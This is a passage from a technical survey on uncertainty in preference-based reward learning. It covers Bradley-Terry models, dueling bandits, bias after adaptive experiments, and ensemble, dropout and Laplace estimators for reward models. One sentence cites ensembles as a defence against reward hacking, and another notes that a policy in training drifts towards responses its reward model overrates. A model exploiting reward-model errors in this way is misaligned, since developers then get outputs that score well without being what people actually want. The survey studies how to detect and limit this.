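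The loss affects the scores more than the predicted choices. When the score gap is 3, its interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9, but the corresponding preference shares are 89% and 98%, a narrower range than at even odds. This is not a problem for a developer who only wants to know which response people prefer. But reinforcement learning uses the size of the score difference. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's odds between the two responses differ by a factor of six from one end of that interval to the other.

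Very large gaps can leave no usable estimate. At a gap of 5, there is about an even chance that all 100 judgements favour the better response. If they do, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. To avoid this, developers put a limit or a penalty on the weights, which biases the estimate towards zero.

The information a comparison gives about a weight depends on the size of the feature difference as well as the odds, so even odds are not always best. If the true weight is 1, a comparison contributes 0.20 when the responses differ by one unit and 0.44 when they differ by 2.4 units, where the better one wins 92% of the time. At five units, the contribution falls to 0.17. Shen and colleagues therefore look for pairs whose features differ a lot but whose outcome is not too predictable.

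Near-certain choices also loosen the theoretical guarantees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that many regret bounds include a factor of one over the smallest value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This factor grows exponentially with the largest gap between scores. If scores range from −5 to 5, the gap can reach 10 and the factor is about 22,000. Their algorithm compares the apparently best response with an opponent that has a promising score or whose gap to the best response is uncertain. The exponential factor then appears only in a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This improves the bound for very long runs, but in an experiment of realistic length the logarithmic term could still dominate because it is multiplied by thousands.

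### How earlier answers distort an interval

Suppose people are evenly split between a new option and an old one. The learner asks one judge, drops the new option if it loses, and asks one more judge if it wins. The new option's recorded win share is then 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true 50%. This happens because the learner stops collecting data after an early loss, so no later win can offset it, while an early win can still be offset by a later loss.

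This bias shrinks in longer runs, but sometimes very slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the bias for UCB1, a standard rule for numerical rewards that picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound. For any option except a single best one, the bias relative to the standard error falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds. With two tied options and rewards of unit variance, their formula gives a bias of 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and 0.095 after a million. This has little effect on an ordinary two-sided interval, but a one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly find the option worse than it is about 6% of the time.

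Other selection rules have a bigger problem with ties. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports simulations of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. In 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds, with two equally good options, the first option's share of the rounds varied almost uniformly between 0 and 1. Its estimated value did not follow a normal distribution, and the usual confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should. When one option was clearly better, the number of times the rule picked each option settled close to a predictable value.

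The standard proof of normality relies on that predictability, called *stability*. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, proved that stability fails under several common rules when two options tie and the data arrive in a few large batches. The ordinary estimate of the difference between the options is then not normal, however large the batches are. If the options differ, the estimate does become normal as the batches grow, but at any given sample size a small enough difference behaves much like a tie. Their result includes upper-confidence-bound rules, which were found to be stable in later work cited by Halder and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the later work lets the rule react after every round, whereas with few batches, small early differences in the data decide how the rule divides a whole batch.

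### What a martingale argument repairs

In the example with one or two judges, if each win counts as +0.5 and each loss as −0.5, the total is −0.5 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 1/4, so its mean is zero. The bias appears only when we divide the total by the number of judgements, which depends on the first answer.

The same is true of the sum $\sum_i(o_i-p_i)z_i$ in the likelihood equation. No matter how the learner uses past answers to choose comparison $i$, the difference $o_i-p_i$ between the outcome and its true probability still averages zero. A gambler betting on a fair coin likewise gains no advantage by setting each stake according to earlier tosses. Such a running total is called a *martingale*, and many results for independent data carry over to it.

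Some of these results limit how far the total can stray under any selection rule, but the intervals built on them are wide. In simulations with numerical rewards, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021, *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*) found that these intervals reliably contained the true value but were very conservative.

The martingale central limit theorem gives narrower intervals. It implies that the total is approximately normal if no single comparison dominates and the accumulated information approaches a predictable amount. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, show how the second condition can fail. Their learner splits the first half of its rounds evenly between two equally good options, then mostly picks whichever came out ahead. Which option gets the extra data is due to chance, and an option's average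 is not normally distributed. The average is approximately normal if the exploration phase is a vanishing share of all rounds, because the answers used to pick the leader are then a negligible part of the data.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy correct this failure by weighting each observation's contribution to the likelihood by the square root of the ratio of a target probability to the probability with which the learner selected that option. With a target of 0.5, an option selected with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 2.24, and one selected with probability 0.9 gets 0.75. The squared weight times the selection probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the variance added per round no longer depends on the history. They tested this on logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear preference model, with two equally good options. Ordinary 90% confidence regions contained the true coefficients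 less than 90% of the time, and more data did not help, while the weighted regions were reliable.

This repair needs every option to keep some minimum chance of being selected, so it doesn't work for a learner that always picks the option that currently looks best. Halder and colleagues instead modify Thompson sampling by increasing the variance of its random draws. In their simulation with four options, this gave intervals with the right coverage at every confidence level from 75% to 99%. They describe the resulting increase in regret as a logarithmic factor, but their settings inflate the variance by a factor of nearly ten, and their regret bound can grow by the same factor.

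All of these arguments assume that the preference model is correct. If $p_i$ is not the true probability of the judge's choice, the terms no longer have mean zero and the interval is centred on the wrong value.

### A learner that explores, then exploits

Lu and colleagues published the final version of their method in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in May 2026. The method ranks $n$ options, such as language models, each with its own list of $d$ weights. In every round, a context arrives, and the learner picks a pair and receives $M$ independent comparisons of it. Some applications rule out certain pairs, so the method first draws a random graph in which each pair is available with probability $q$. With $q=1$, the learner can compare any two options.

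In each round $t$ up to $T_0$, the learner explores with probability $1/t^\alpha$ by comparing a random pair of available options. Otherwise it compares the option with the highest estimated score in the current context against a random available opponent. With $\alpha=1/4$, the probability of exploring is 56% in round 10 and 27% in round 200, so about 70 of the first 200 rounds are fully random. After $T_0$, the learner always compares the option with the highest estimated score against a random opponent. It refits all the weights after every round.

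Because the opponent is chosen at random, the learner keeps comparing weak options with the rest even after exploration stops, when they almost never come first. The drawback is that some comparisons pair a strong option with a very weak one and yield little information.

In the second stage the fit includes a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which keeps the weights finite but shrinks them. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and the information grows in proportion to that number, so the shrinkage fades no faster than the standard error. An interval around the penalized estimate would therefore stay off-centre even with a great deal of data. Lu and colleagues correct this with one further step:

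$$\hat\theta^{d}=\hat\theta-\hat\Phi\,\nabla L(\hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the negative log-likelihood without the penalty. The matrix $\hat\Phi$ acts as the inverse of the information matrix, adjusted for the convention that the options' weights sum to zero. Suppose we estimate a single gap, and one option wins 73 of 100 comparisons. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is 0.99, and a penalty with $\lambda=5$ lowers it to 0.80. At 0.80 the model predicts 69 wins, four fewer than observed, and the information is 21.4. The correction adds $4/21.4=0.19$, which brings the estimate back to 0.99.

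Under the assumptions of their main theorem on inference, the error in each option's corrected weights is approximately normal, with covariance given by that option's block of $\hat\Phi$. A 95% interval for one weight is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the matching diagonal entry. The theorem covers one option at a time, so it does not by itself give an interval for the gap between two options. That interval also depends on the covariance between the two options' estimates.

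A second theorem covers regret. After the first stage, the errors in the weights shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$ up to logarithms, so the option the learner puts first in round $t$ is worse than the best one by at most a similar amount. Summing $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $T$ rounds gives about $2\sqrt{T}$. The average regret is therefore of order $T^{-1/2}$, again up to logarithms, and quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves it.

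### What the theorems assume

Besides the varied contexts from the previous section, the theorems assume that judges follow the contextual Bradley-Terry model and that contexts are drawn independently. The differences between options must also stay bounded, which prevents all comparisons from becoming near-certain.

A further condition limits near-ties by requiring that the probability of an option's score lying within $\delta$ of its best rival's grow at most in proportion to $\delta$. This is reasonable when contexts vary smoothly and the options differ. It fails for two copies of the same model that tie for best on a substantial share of the prompts, and ties are exactly where ordinary intervals become unreliable. If the condition holds as stated, the regret bound appears loose. A wrong pick requires a near-tie, and near-ties become rarer as the margin of error shrinks, so the average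 regret should fall roughly as $1/T$.

The most demanding requirement is the length of the first stage. With $\alpha=1/4$, the formula for $T_0$ includes the twelfth power of the number of options. For five options and the other settings of Lu and colleagues' smaller simulation, it gives about 1.6 billion rounds, even if the unspecified constant in front is only 1, while the simulation used a first stage of 200. The proof assumes the longer first stage. The method may work with far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover experiments of ordinary size.

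The normality theorem also lets the number of options grow without limit along with the number of rounds. *Recent advances in the Bradley-Terry Model* (2026) describes a 2023 result for a simpler ranking problem, in which $n$ options have fixed scores. Even this proof needs at least $(n\log n)^2$ comparisons of every available pair, which is 65 per pair for five options and 530 for ten.

### Simulations with five and ten options

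The proofs provide little information about small experiments, so much of the evidence comes from simulations. Lu and colleagues used ten-dimensional contexts and 500 rounds, with a first stage of 200 rounds. One simulation had five options and 20 comparisons per round, which gives 10,000 comparisons for 50 weights, or 200 per weight. The other had ten options and 50 comparisons per round, which gives 25,000 comparisons for 100 weights, or 250 per weight.

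Over 500 repetitions, the share of intervals that contained the true weight approached 95% with more rounds. The share for a single weight is accurate to about two percentage points. The intervals therefore worked well after a much shorter first stage than the theory requires, at least when the preference model is correct.

The setting was favourable in other respects. Both simulations are symmetric, so each option is the best equally often, which helps meet the condition on contexts. With five options and a 30% chance of linking each pair, only about a quarter of random graphs connect all the options. The intervals exist only for connected graphs, so the reported coverage must come from those. Lu and colleagues also did not test one comparison per round, the usual case in language-model training.

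The experiment compared the proposed rule with four alternatives, averaging results over 200 repetitions. A learner that never stopped exploring had the smallest estimation error but much higher regret after round 200. A learner that never explored did badly on both measures.

The other two alternatives used upper confidence bounds. Both chose as the first option the one whose estimated score plus a multiple of its standard error was highest, then drew its opponent at random. The version without an exploration stage did about as badly as never exploring, and the version with one still did worse than the two-stage method. Lu and colleagues explain that the intervals for all options have similar widths, so the added amount barely changes which option comes first.

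This is weaker evidence against upper confidence bounds than it looks. Lu and colleagues built both versions themselves because they knew of no existing method for their model, and neither version uses uncertainty to choose the opponent. They did not test rules that use uncertainty to choose both options, such as the one Zhang, Li and colleagues propose.

### Five language models and 100 anatomy questions

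For a test on real text, Lu and colleagues took 100 anatomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The options being compared were the language models LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into a vector, then reduced the vector to ten numbers, which served as the context. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, 3,000 of them in the first stage, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

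The two-stage method again had low regret and a low estimation error. The learner that kept exploring ended with a smaller error but a larger regret. In the final ranking, GPT-4o mini came first, and GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 were ahead of Alpaca and LLaMA-1.

GPT-4 judged all the comparisons, with no human judges, and two of the five models come from the same company as GPT-4. Because no true weights were known, Lu and colleagues fitted their model to all of GPT-4's comparisons and treated the result as the truth. The reported error therefore measures how quickly the learner approaches the full-data estimate. If the linear model misdescribes GPT-4's choices, both estimates contain the same mistake and the error can still go to zero. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the intervals have the right coverage on real preferences.

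The final ranking also conflicts with the theory, which requires each option to be the best in a sufficiently varied set of contexts. Lu and colleagues rank one model above another only if its estimated score is higher on more than 95% of the questions, so each of the four models below GPT-4o mini can be the best on at most four of the 100 questions. Four questions can't vary in all ten dimensions of the context. The method still produced a sensible ranking, but its guarantees don't cover this case.

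Regret is low in all of these experiments, but it is measured only on the first option of each pair. Zhang, Li and colleagues count both options, and by that measure the average regret of the two-stage method would never approach zero, because the second option, the opponent, is always chosen at random. In the simulation with ten options, a random opponent scores on average about 1.2 points below the best option in every round. That is acceptable when paid judges compare the answers for a ranking. In a live service where users rely on both answers, half of the answers they see would not improve.

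## Estimating the uncertainty of a neural reward model

For a reward model with four billion parameters, the information matrix from the previous section would have $1.6\times10^{19}$ entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take 32 million terabytes, and computing the interval would also require inverting it. Developers therefore use substitutes, most of which produce several plausible reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

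### Why the linear formula stops working

Besides being hard to store, the matrix has no inverse. Each comparison adds information about a single direction in the space of weights, so 60,000 comparisons cover at most 60,000 of the four billion directions. A penalty on the weights makes the matrix invertible, but the margin of error in the remaining directions then comes from the penalty and not from the data.

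The formula also assumes that the score changes in proportion to the weights. But in a deep network, changing one weight alters the effect of others, and two training runs can end at very different weights that fit the comparisons equally well. A margin calculated around one of these solutions doesn't account for the other. The theorems for neural dueling bandits avoid this difficulty only for the unrealistically wide networks described earlier.

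### Separately trained reward models

The most direct substitute is an *ensemble*. The developer trains $K$ reward models on the same task with different random seeds, and often with different resamplings of the data. The average of their scores serves as the estimate and the standard deviation as its uncertainty:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

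Suppose five members give one response the scores 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and another response the scores 2.5, 0.1, 1.4, −0.6 and 1.6. Both averages are 1.0, but $u$ is 0.16 for the first response and 1.24 for the second.

Training an ensemble of $K$ networks takes $K$ times as much compute as training one, and every new response has to pass through all $K$, so full ensembles are usually small. A small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the variance between its members' scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) gives the relative error of this estimate as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for normally distributed scores, which is 71% with five members, 32% with twenty and 14% with a hundred.

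Another problem is that comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. If one member scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 11 and 10, they agree on the preference, but the standard deviation of A's score is about 7. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Both members would then score A and B close to 0.5 and −0.5. Alternatively, the developer can measure disagreement about the probability that A beats B, which depends only on the difference between their scores.

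Neither remedy helps when all the members make the same mistake.

### An early negative result

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested ensembles on about 93,000 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Every member started from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiments. Only the last layer started with new random weights, though training could change all the layers. Each member trained on a different random half of the data.

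To simulate active selection, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random, picked the one on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most, and only then saw the human label. After 4,096 labels, it was no more accurate than a learner that had picked at random. Neither Thompson sampling nor choosing the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50% did any better. Christiano and colleagues had reported that a similar variance-based method helped on most of their robot and Atari tasks.

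The ensemble's average predictions were nonetheless well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often people made each choice fairly closely. To check epistemic uncertainty separately, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model trained on the full dataset, which gave them the true probability of every choice. They then compared the ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so the variance explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

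That correlation is easy to misread, because even a perfect margin of error predicts only the typical size of an error. If the true margins varied by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, even exact estimates of them would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the squared errors. The failure to beat random selection on human labels is therefore the more serious finding. That finding is also limited, because the task was narrow and the learner could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, few of which may have been very informative.

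Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5 language models from scratch, five times at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of sixteen responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and assistant dialogue. Models that shared the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses.

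Ensembles with different pretraining were also more reliable when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to guide a policy. This largely supports the earlier suspicion, but most developers can't afford to pretrain several language models. Different pretraining didn't remove every shared error. In one case, all members gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. Members that learn from the same comparisons can learn the same accidental association between length and quality, whatever their starting weights.

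### Sharing most of the network

A much cheaper ensemble uses one language model and several small output networks, called heads. The language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding $e(x,y)$ once, and each head computes its own score from that embedding:

$$r_k(x,y)=h_k\big(e(x,y)\big)$$

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante et al., February 2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from a group at ETH Zurich, uses twenty heads, each with two layers of 128 units. If the embedding has 2,560 numbers, each head has about 344,000 weights, and all twenty add less than 0.2% to a model with four billion parameters. During training, a penalty keeps each head's weights near their own random starting values, so that the heads don't all converge on one function.

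The heads all take the same frozen embedding as input, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about anything the embedding leaves out. For example, if a response with a real citation and one with an invented citation have the same embedding, each head gives both responses the same score.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the language model as well. Each member leaves a large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

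$$W_k=W+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}B_kA_k$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank, the inner dimension of the product, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $\rho=16$, the value in *RewardUQ*, a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix needs 82,000 trainable weights instead of 6.6 million. Memory use stays low, but the members' internal calculations differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so scoring each response takes a full pass through the language model for every member. *RewardUQ* uses eight adapters and models of at most four billion parameters because of the compute required.

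*UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. That makes sense if features inside the network have to change, because training only a linear head leaves them fixed. However, every adapter still starts from the same pretrained weights, which is the problem Gleave and Irving suspected.

### Dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. If the developer keeps it switched on afterwards, repeated passes give different scores, and their spread can serve as $u$:

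$$r_k(x,y)=r(x,y;m_k),\qquad m_k\sim\text{random dropout mask}$$

*RewardUQ* tests a version that computes the score from the probabilities of a language model trained with DPO. The random mask is applied just before the output layer, so the model runs most of its layers once and repeats only the last step for each of twenty masks. Training takes a lot of compute because DPO changes the whole language model.

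Dropout is a flawed measure of epistemic uncertainty because the basic method has no term for how much evidence the learner has. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that, at a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every item in the dataset leaves the spread of predictions unchanged. If a score difference of 1 rests on a single feature and the dropout rate is 10%, then after the usual rescaling the predicted difference is 0 in a tenth of the passes and 1.11 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The standard deviation would be the same after a hundred comparisons and after a million, whereas the true margin of error would shrink a hundredfold. Exact duplicates are a contrived case, as the paper acknowledges, and some variants learn the dropout rate from data.

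### A Gaussian around the last layer

The linear formula itself becomes usable again if the developer freezes the language model and treats only the last layer as unknown. The score is then $r(x,y)=w^\top e(x,y)$. A *Laplace approximation* finds the most probable weights and fits a Gaussian distribution around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away:

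$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top H^{-1}e(x,y)}$$

The vector $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ is larger when the developer more strongly expects small weights. Apart from the $\lambda I$ term, the matrix is the information matrix from the previous section. With 2,560 features, the matrix has 6.6 million entries, so it is easy to store and invert.

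Recomputing all the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ whenever the weights change is slow, so *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves them out. Because these factors are never larger than 0.25, the simplified standard deviation is at most half of what the full formula gives where the data outweigh $\lambda$, and the developer has to tune a multiplier to get sensible bounds. The scaled standard deviation is useful for ranking responses by uncertainty, but it no longer gives an interval with a stated confidence level.

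The same approximation also works for the weights of a LoRA adapter, with the gradient of the score in place of the embedding. It then covers uncertainty about the features, which the last-layer version and small heads both miss because they treat the embedding as fixed. However, a rank-16 adapter for a single 2,560-by-2,560 matrix would need a covariance matrix with 6.7 billion entries, so further approximation is unavoidable. In both versions, a Gaussian fitted around one solution also misses other solutions that fit equally well.

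### Fixed random priors

The members of a plain ensemble can agree on scores that the data do not determine. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of detail and humour, and none of the responses in the data are humorous. If a penalty pulls all weights towards zero, the humour weight becomes zero in every member. The ensemble then shows no uncertainty about how humour affects the score, although the data contain no information about it.

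Osband and colleagues add a randomly chosen function $p_k$ to each member and never train it:

$$r_k(x,y)=f_k(x,y)+p_k(x,y)$$

Training adjusts only $f_k$, so that the sum $f_k + p_k$ fits the data. Suppose one member's random function $p_k$ has a humour weight of 0.8 and another's has −1.1. Training offsets neither weight, because no comparison involves humour, so the two members disagree by 1.9 points on a response with one unit of humour. They agree on detail, because there is enough data about it for $f_k$ to compensate for $p_k$.

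In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member also trains on labels with fresh random noise. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, where $f_k$ may cancel the random function even far from the data. The developer also has to choose how large the random functions are. Pulling each member's weights towards its own random starting values has a similar purpose and also gives exact samples in the linear case, but separate random functions worked much better in the reported reinforcement-learning experiments.

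An *epistemic neural network* produces many such members from a single set of weights. It takes an extra random input $\xi$, called the epistemic index, and each value of $\xi$ gives a different plausible score. An ordinary ensemble fits this description with the member's number as the index. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, propose a small add-on called an *epinet*. Applied to a reward model, it gives

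$$r(x,y,\xi)=m\big(e(x,y)\big)+g\big(e(x,y),\xi\big)+g_0\big(e(x,y),\xi\big).$$

The term $m$ is the ordinary score, $g$ is a small trainable network and $g_0$ is a fixed random prior. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) suggests that the base can be a large network and $e$ its last layer of features. Training the epinet doesn't change these features, so the software can compute them once and then try many values of $\xi$ with little extra compute.

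On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues found that an epinet predicted several labels jointly better than an ensemble of 100 networks did, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. Joint predictions reveal epistemic uncertainty that single predictions can hide. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give a response a 0.5 chance of being chosen, the probability that two judges both choose it is 0.25. If one model gives it 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average for one judge is still 0.5, but the probability that both judges choose it is 0.41. Osband and colleagues also prove that a network can predict single labels well and still support decisions no better than random guessing.

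Photographs nearly always have one clear label, while judges of text often disagree, so the result may be weaker for preferences. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a reward model by putting an epistemic network on top of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano. When they used the reward model's uncertainty to select comparisons, they needed far fewer to reach a given performance than with the best rule they tried that used a single reward estimate. Later work from Google DeepMind uses the hundred-member network mentioned at the start.

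This result is much better than Gleave and Irving's, but the two experiments differed in several ways. Here the learner could choose among 100 fresh responses to each prompt, it used a different rule for picking pairs, and the judge was a simulation that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty estimates from a frozen language model can be useful, but not that they would have helped on the earlier human comparisons.

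### Noise and small gaps

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response. This looks like an uncertainty estimate, and some developers use such distributional rewards to penalise uncertain responses in training. But the variance mainly describes noise in the judgements. Under this model, the score of each response is itself random:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\varepsilon\big)\Big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,s_1^2+s_2^2)$$

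Maximum likelihood raises the variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ when judges choose less predictably than the gap suggests. If people disagree about a kind of response, the variance stays high no matter how many of them the learner asks. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin. After many tosses, a network trained to reproduce the outcomes assigns 50% probability to each side, the most uncertain prediction possible, but a learner's belief about the coin's bias has narrowed to a small range around 50%.

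The network predicts the variance as well as the mean, so the variance may be too low on an unfamiliar response. Its effect can also be hard to distinguish from that of the mean. If the mean rewards of two responses differ by 2 and each has a variance of 2, the model predicts that the better response wins about 78% of the time. It predicts the same if the means differ by 1.25 and both variances are zero.

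A small gap between two scores does not measure epistemic uncertainty either. If the members of an ensemble put the gap at 1, 3 and 5, the average gap is large but its size is very uncertain. The members may also all agree that a choice has even odds, as with the two paraphrases in the first section, and then the gap is small but so is the epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving got poor results from choosing comparisons near even odds, which they attributed to many of those pairs having noisy human labels.

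### Testing the bounds

*RewardUQ* puts four of these estimators on a common scale: small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Gaussian last layer. Each gives a response the bounds $r\pm\beta u$, where $\beta$ is a chosen multiplier. The bounds on a preference probability come from the largest and the smallest gap that the two score intervals allow:

$$\overline{p}=\sigma(\overline{r}_1-\underline{r}_2),\qquad \underline{p}=\sigma(\underline{r}_1-\overline{r}_2)$$

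For scores of $2.0\pm0.4$ and $0.5\pm0.6$, the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is 82%, with bounds of 62% and 92%. These bounds ignore that errors on similar responses tend to be correlated. If two near-identical responses each have a score of $1\pm1$, the bounds are 12% and 88%, even if every ensemble member gives both responses the same score.

A prediction counts as *confident* when the two score intervals don't overlap, and as *true* when the response that people preferred has the higher score. Five invented comparisons cover all the combinations:

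| Comparison | Score of the preferred response | Score of the rejected response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | Confident, true |
| 2 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | Unconfident, true |
| 3 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | Confident, false |
| 4 | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 1.0 ± 0.6 | Unconfident, false |
| 5 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | Confident, true |

The accuracy $A$ is 3/5, or 0.6. The confident-true rate (CT) is 2/5, or 0.4, and the confident-false rate (CF) is 1/5, or 0.2. *RewardUQ* combines the three in a ranking score:

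$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{A+\alpha(1-A)}-\frac{CF}{(1-A)+\alpha A}$$

At $\alpha=0$, the score compares how often correct and incorrect predictions are confident, so a model with low accuracy can score well. At $\alpha=1$, it is CT minus CF. The paper uses $\alpha=0.2$, which gives $0.4/0.68-0.2/0.52=0.20$ for the table. Without any uncertainty estimate, all five predictions would be confident and the score would be 0.11. With extremely wide intervals, none would be confident and the score would be zero.

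The score also depends on $\beta$. Doubling all the margins in the table leaves only comparison 5 confident and raises the score to 0.29, without changing the ranking of responses by uncertainty. *RewardUQ* sets $\beta$ to 2 for small heads and dropout and to 0.5 for the Gaussian last layer, so part of any difference between methods may come from that setting. A correct prediction can also count as confident-false if the judge picks the worse response, which happens 18% of the time when the true gap is 1.5.

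The test also measures calibration, using the *expected calibration error*. The software groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of judges who agreed. For example, if it predicts 80% for each of 100 comparisons and is right on 70, and predicts 60% for each of another 100 and is right on 58, the differences are 0.10 and 0.02, and the error is their average, 0.06. *RewardUQ* also counts each comparison in reverse order, because a 70% chance for one response is a 30% chance for the other.

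The calibration error of the bounds counts only cases where the preferred share falls outside them. A group of comparisons with an average lower bound of 75% adds 0.05 to the average error if the preferred share is 70%, and nothing if it is 80%. Bounds of 0% and 100% would therefore have zero error but be useless, so this error needs to be reported with the confident-true rate. We cannot tell from either calibration error whether the interval for a particular pair contains that pair's true probability, because the data usually contain one judgement per pair. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was well calibrated on average, but disagreement among its members only weakly predicted its errors.

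*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests that last property more directly. It ranks test items by estimated uncertainty, keeps the least uncertain half and measures the prediction error on that half. For a model without uncertainty estimates, it measures the error on random halves. This shows whether the estimates separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, without depending on a multiplier such as $\beta$. The comparison includes dropout and ensembles as well as conformal methods, which set the width of an interval from errors on held-out data.

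### No method won everywhere

*RewardUQ* trained its estimators on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons labeled by AI; Skywork, with 77,000; and Tulu 3, with 273,000. It started from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that the makers of Skywork had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. It chose the settings on UltraFeedback, rejecting any with a calibration error above 0.05 for predictions or 0.01 for bounds, and then measured the results on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

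The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of estimator. Small heads and the Gaussian last layer gained a lot from starting with a trained reward model, because they can't improve a poor embedding. When they started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can change the embedding. The Gaussian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback.

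A better starting model helps partly because it is more accurate, which raises the ranking score. A model already trained on 26 million preference pairs also has less to learn from another 62,000. Confident-true rates rose too, so the gain was not limited to the point estimates. Since most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, *RewardUQ* concludes that many of them could have got better results with the same estimator by using a better starting model.

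Larger models had higher ranking scores, but the gains shrank as size increased. Confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors typically below 0.10 for predictions and 0.04 for bounds, but the error of the bounds rose sharply for small heads on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

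The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models, because the settings of the training algorithm would have made the estimators harder to compare. The estimators' ranking on RewardBench may not hold during policy training, because RewardBench consists of fixed responses, while a policy in training drifts towards responses that its reward model overrates. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models that agreed on ordinary summaries agreed less and less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

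## Choosing which two responses to compare

Sixteen responses to one prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the judge usually sees only one pair. A selection rule picks that pair, in most cases using the responses' estimated scores and margins of error. Some rules with good regret guarantees have produced worse trained models than picking two responses at random.

### Six rules and one prompt

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.0 ± 0.1, B 0.8 ± 0.4, C −0.2 ± 0.9 and D −1.5 ± 0.3, where each margin is one estimated standard deviation. As before, the bounds on each preference probability come from the smallest and largest gaps that these intervals allow. For A against C they are $\sigma(0.9-0.7)$, or 55.0%, and $\sigma(1.1+1.1)$, or 90.0%. The same arithmetic works for all six pairs:

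| Pair | Lowest probability that the first wins | Estimate | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 42.6% | 55.0% | 66.8% | 24.3 |
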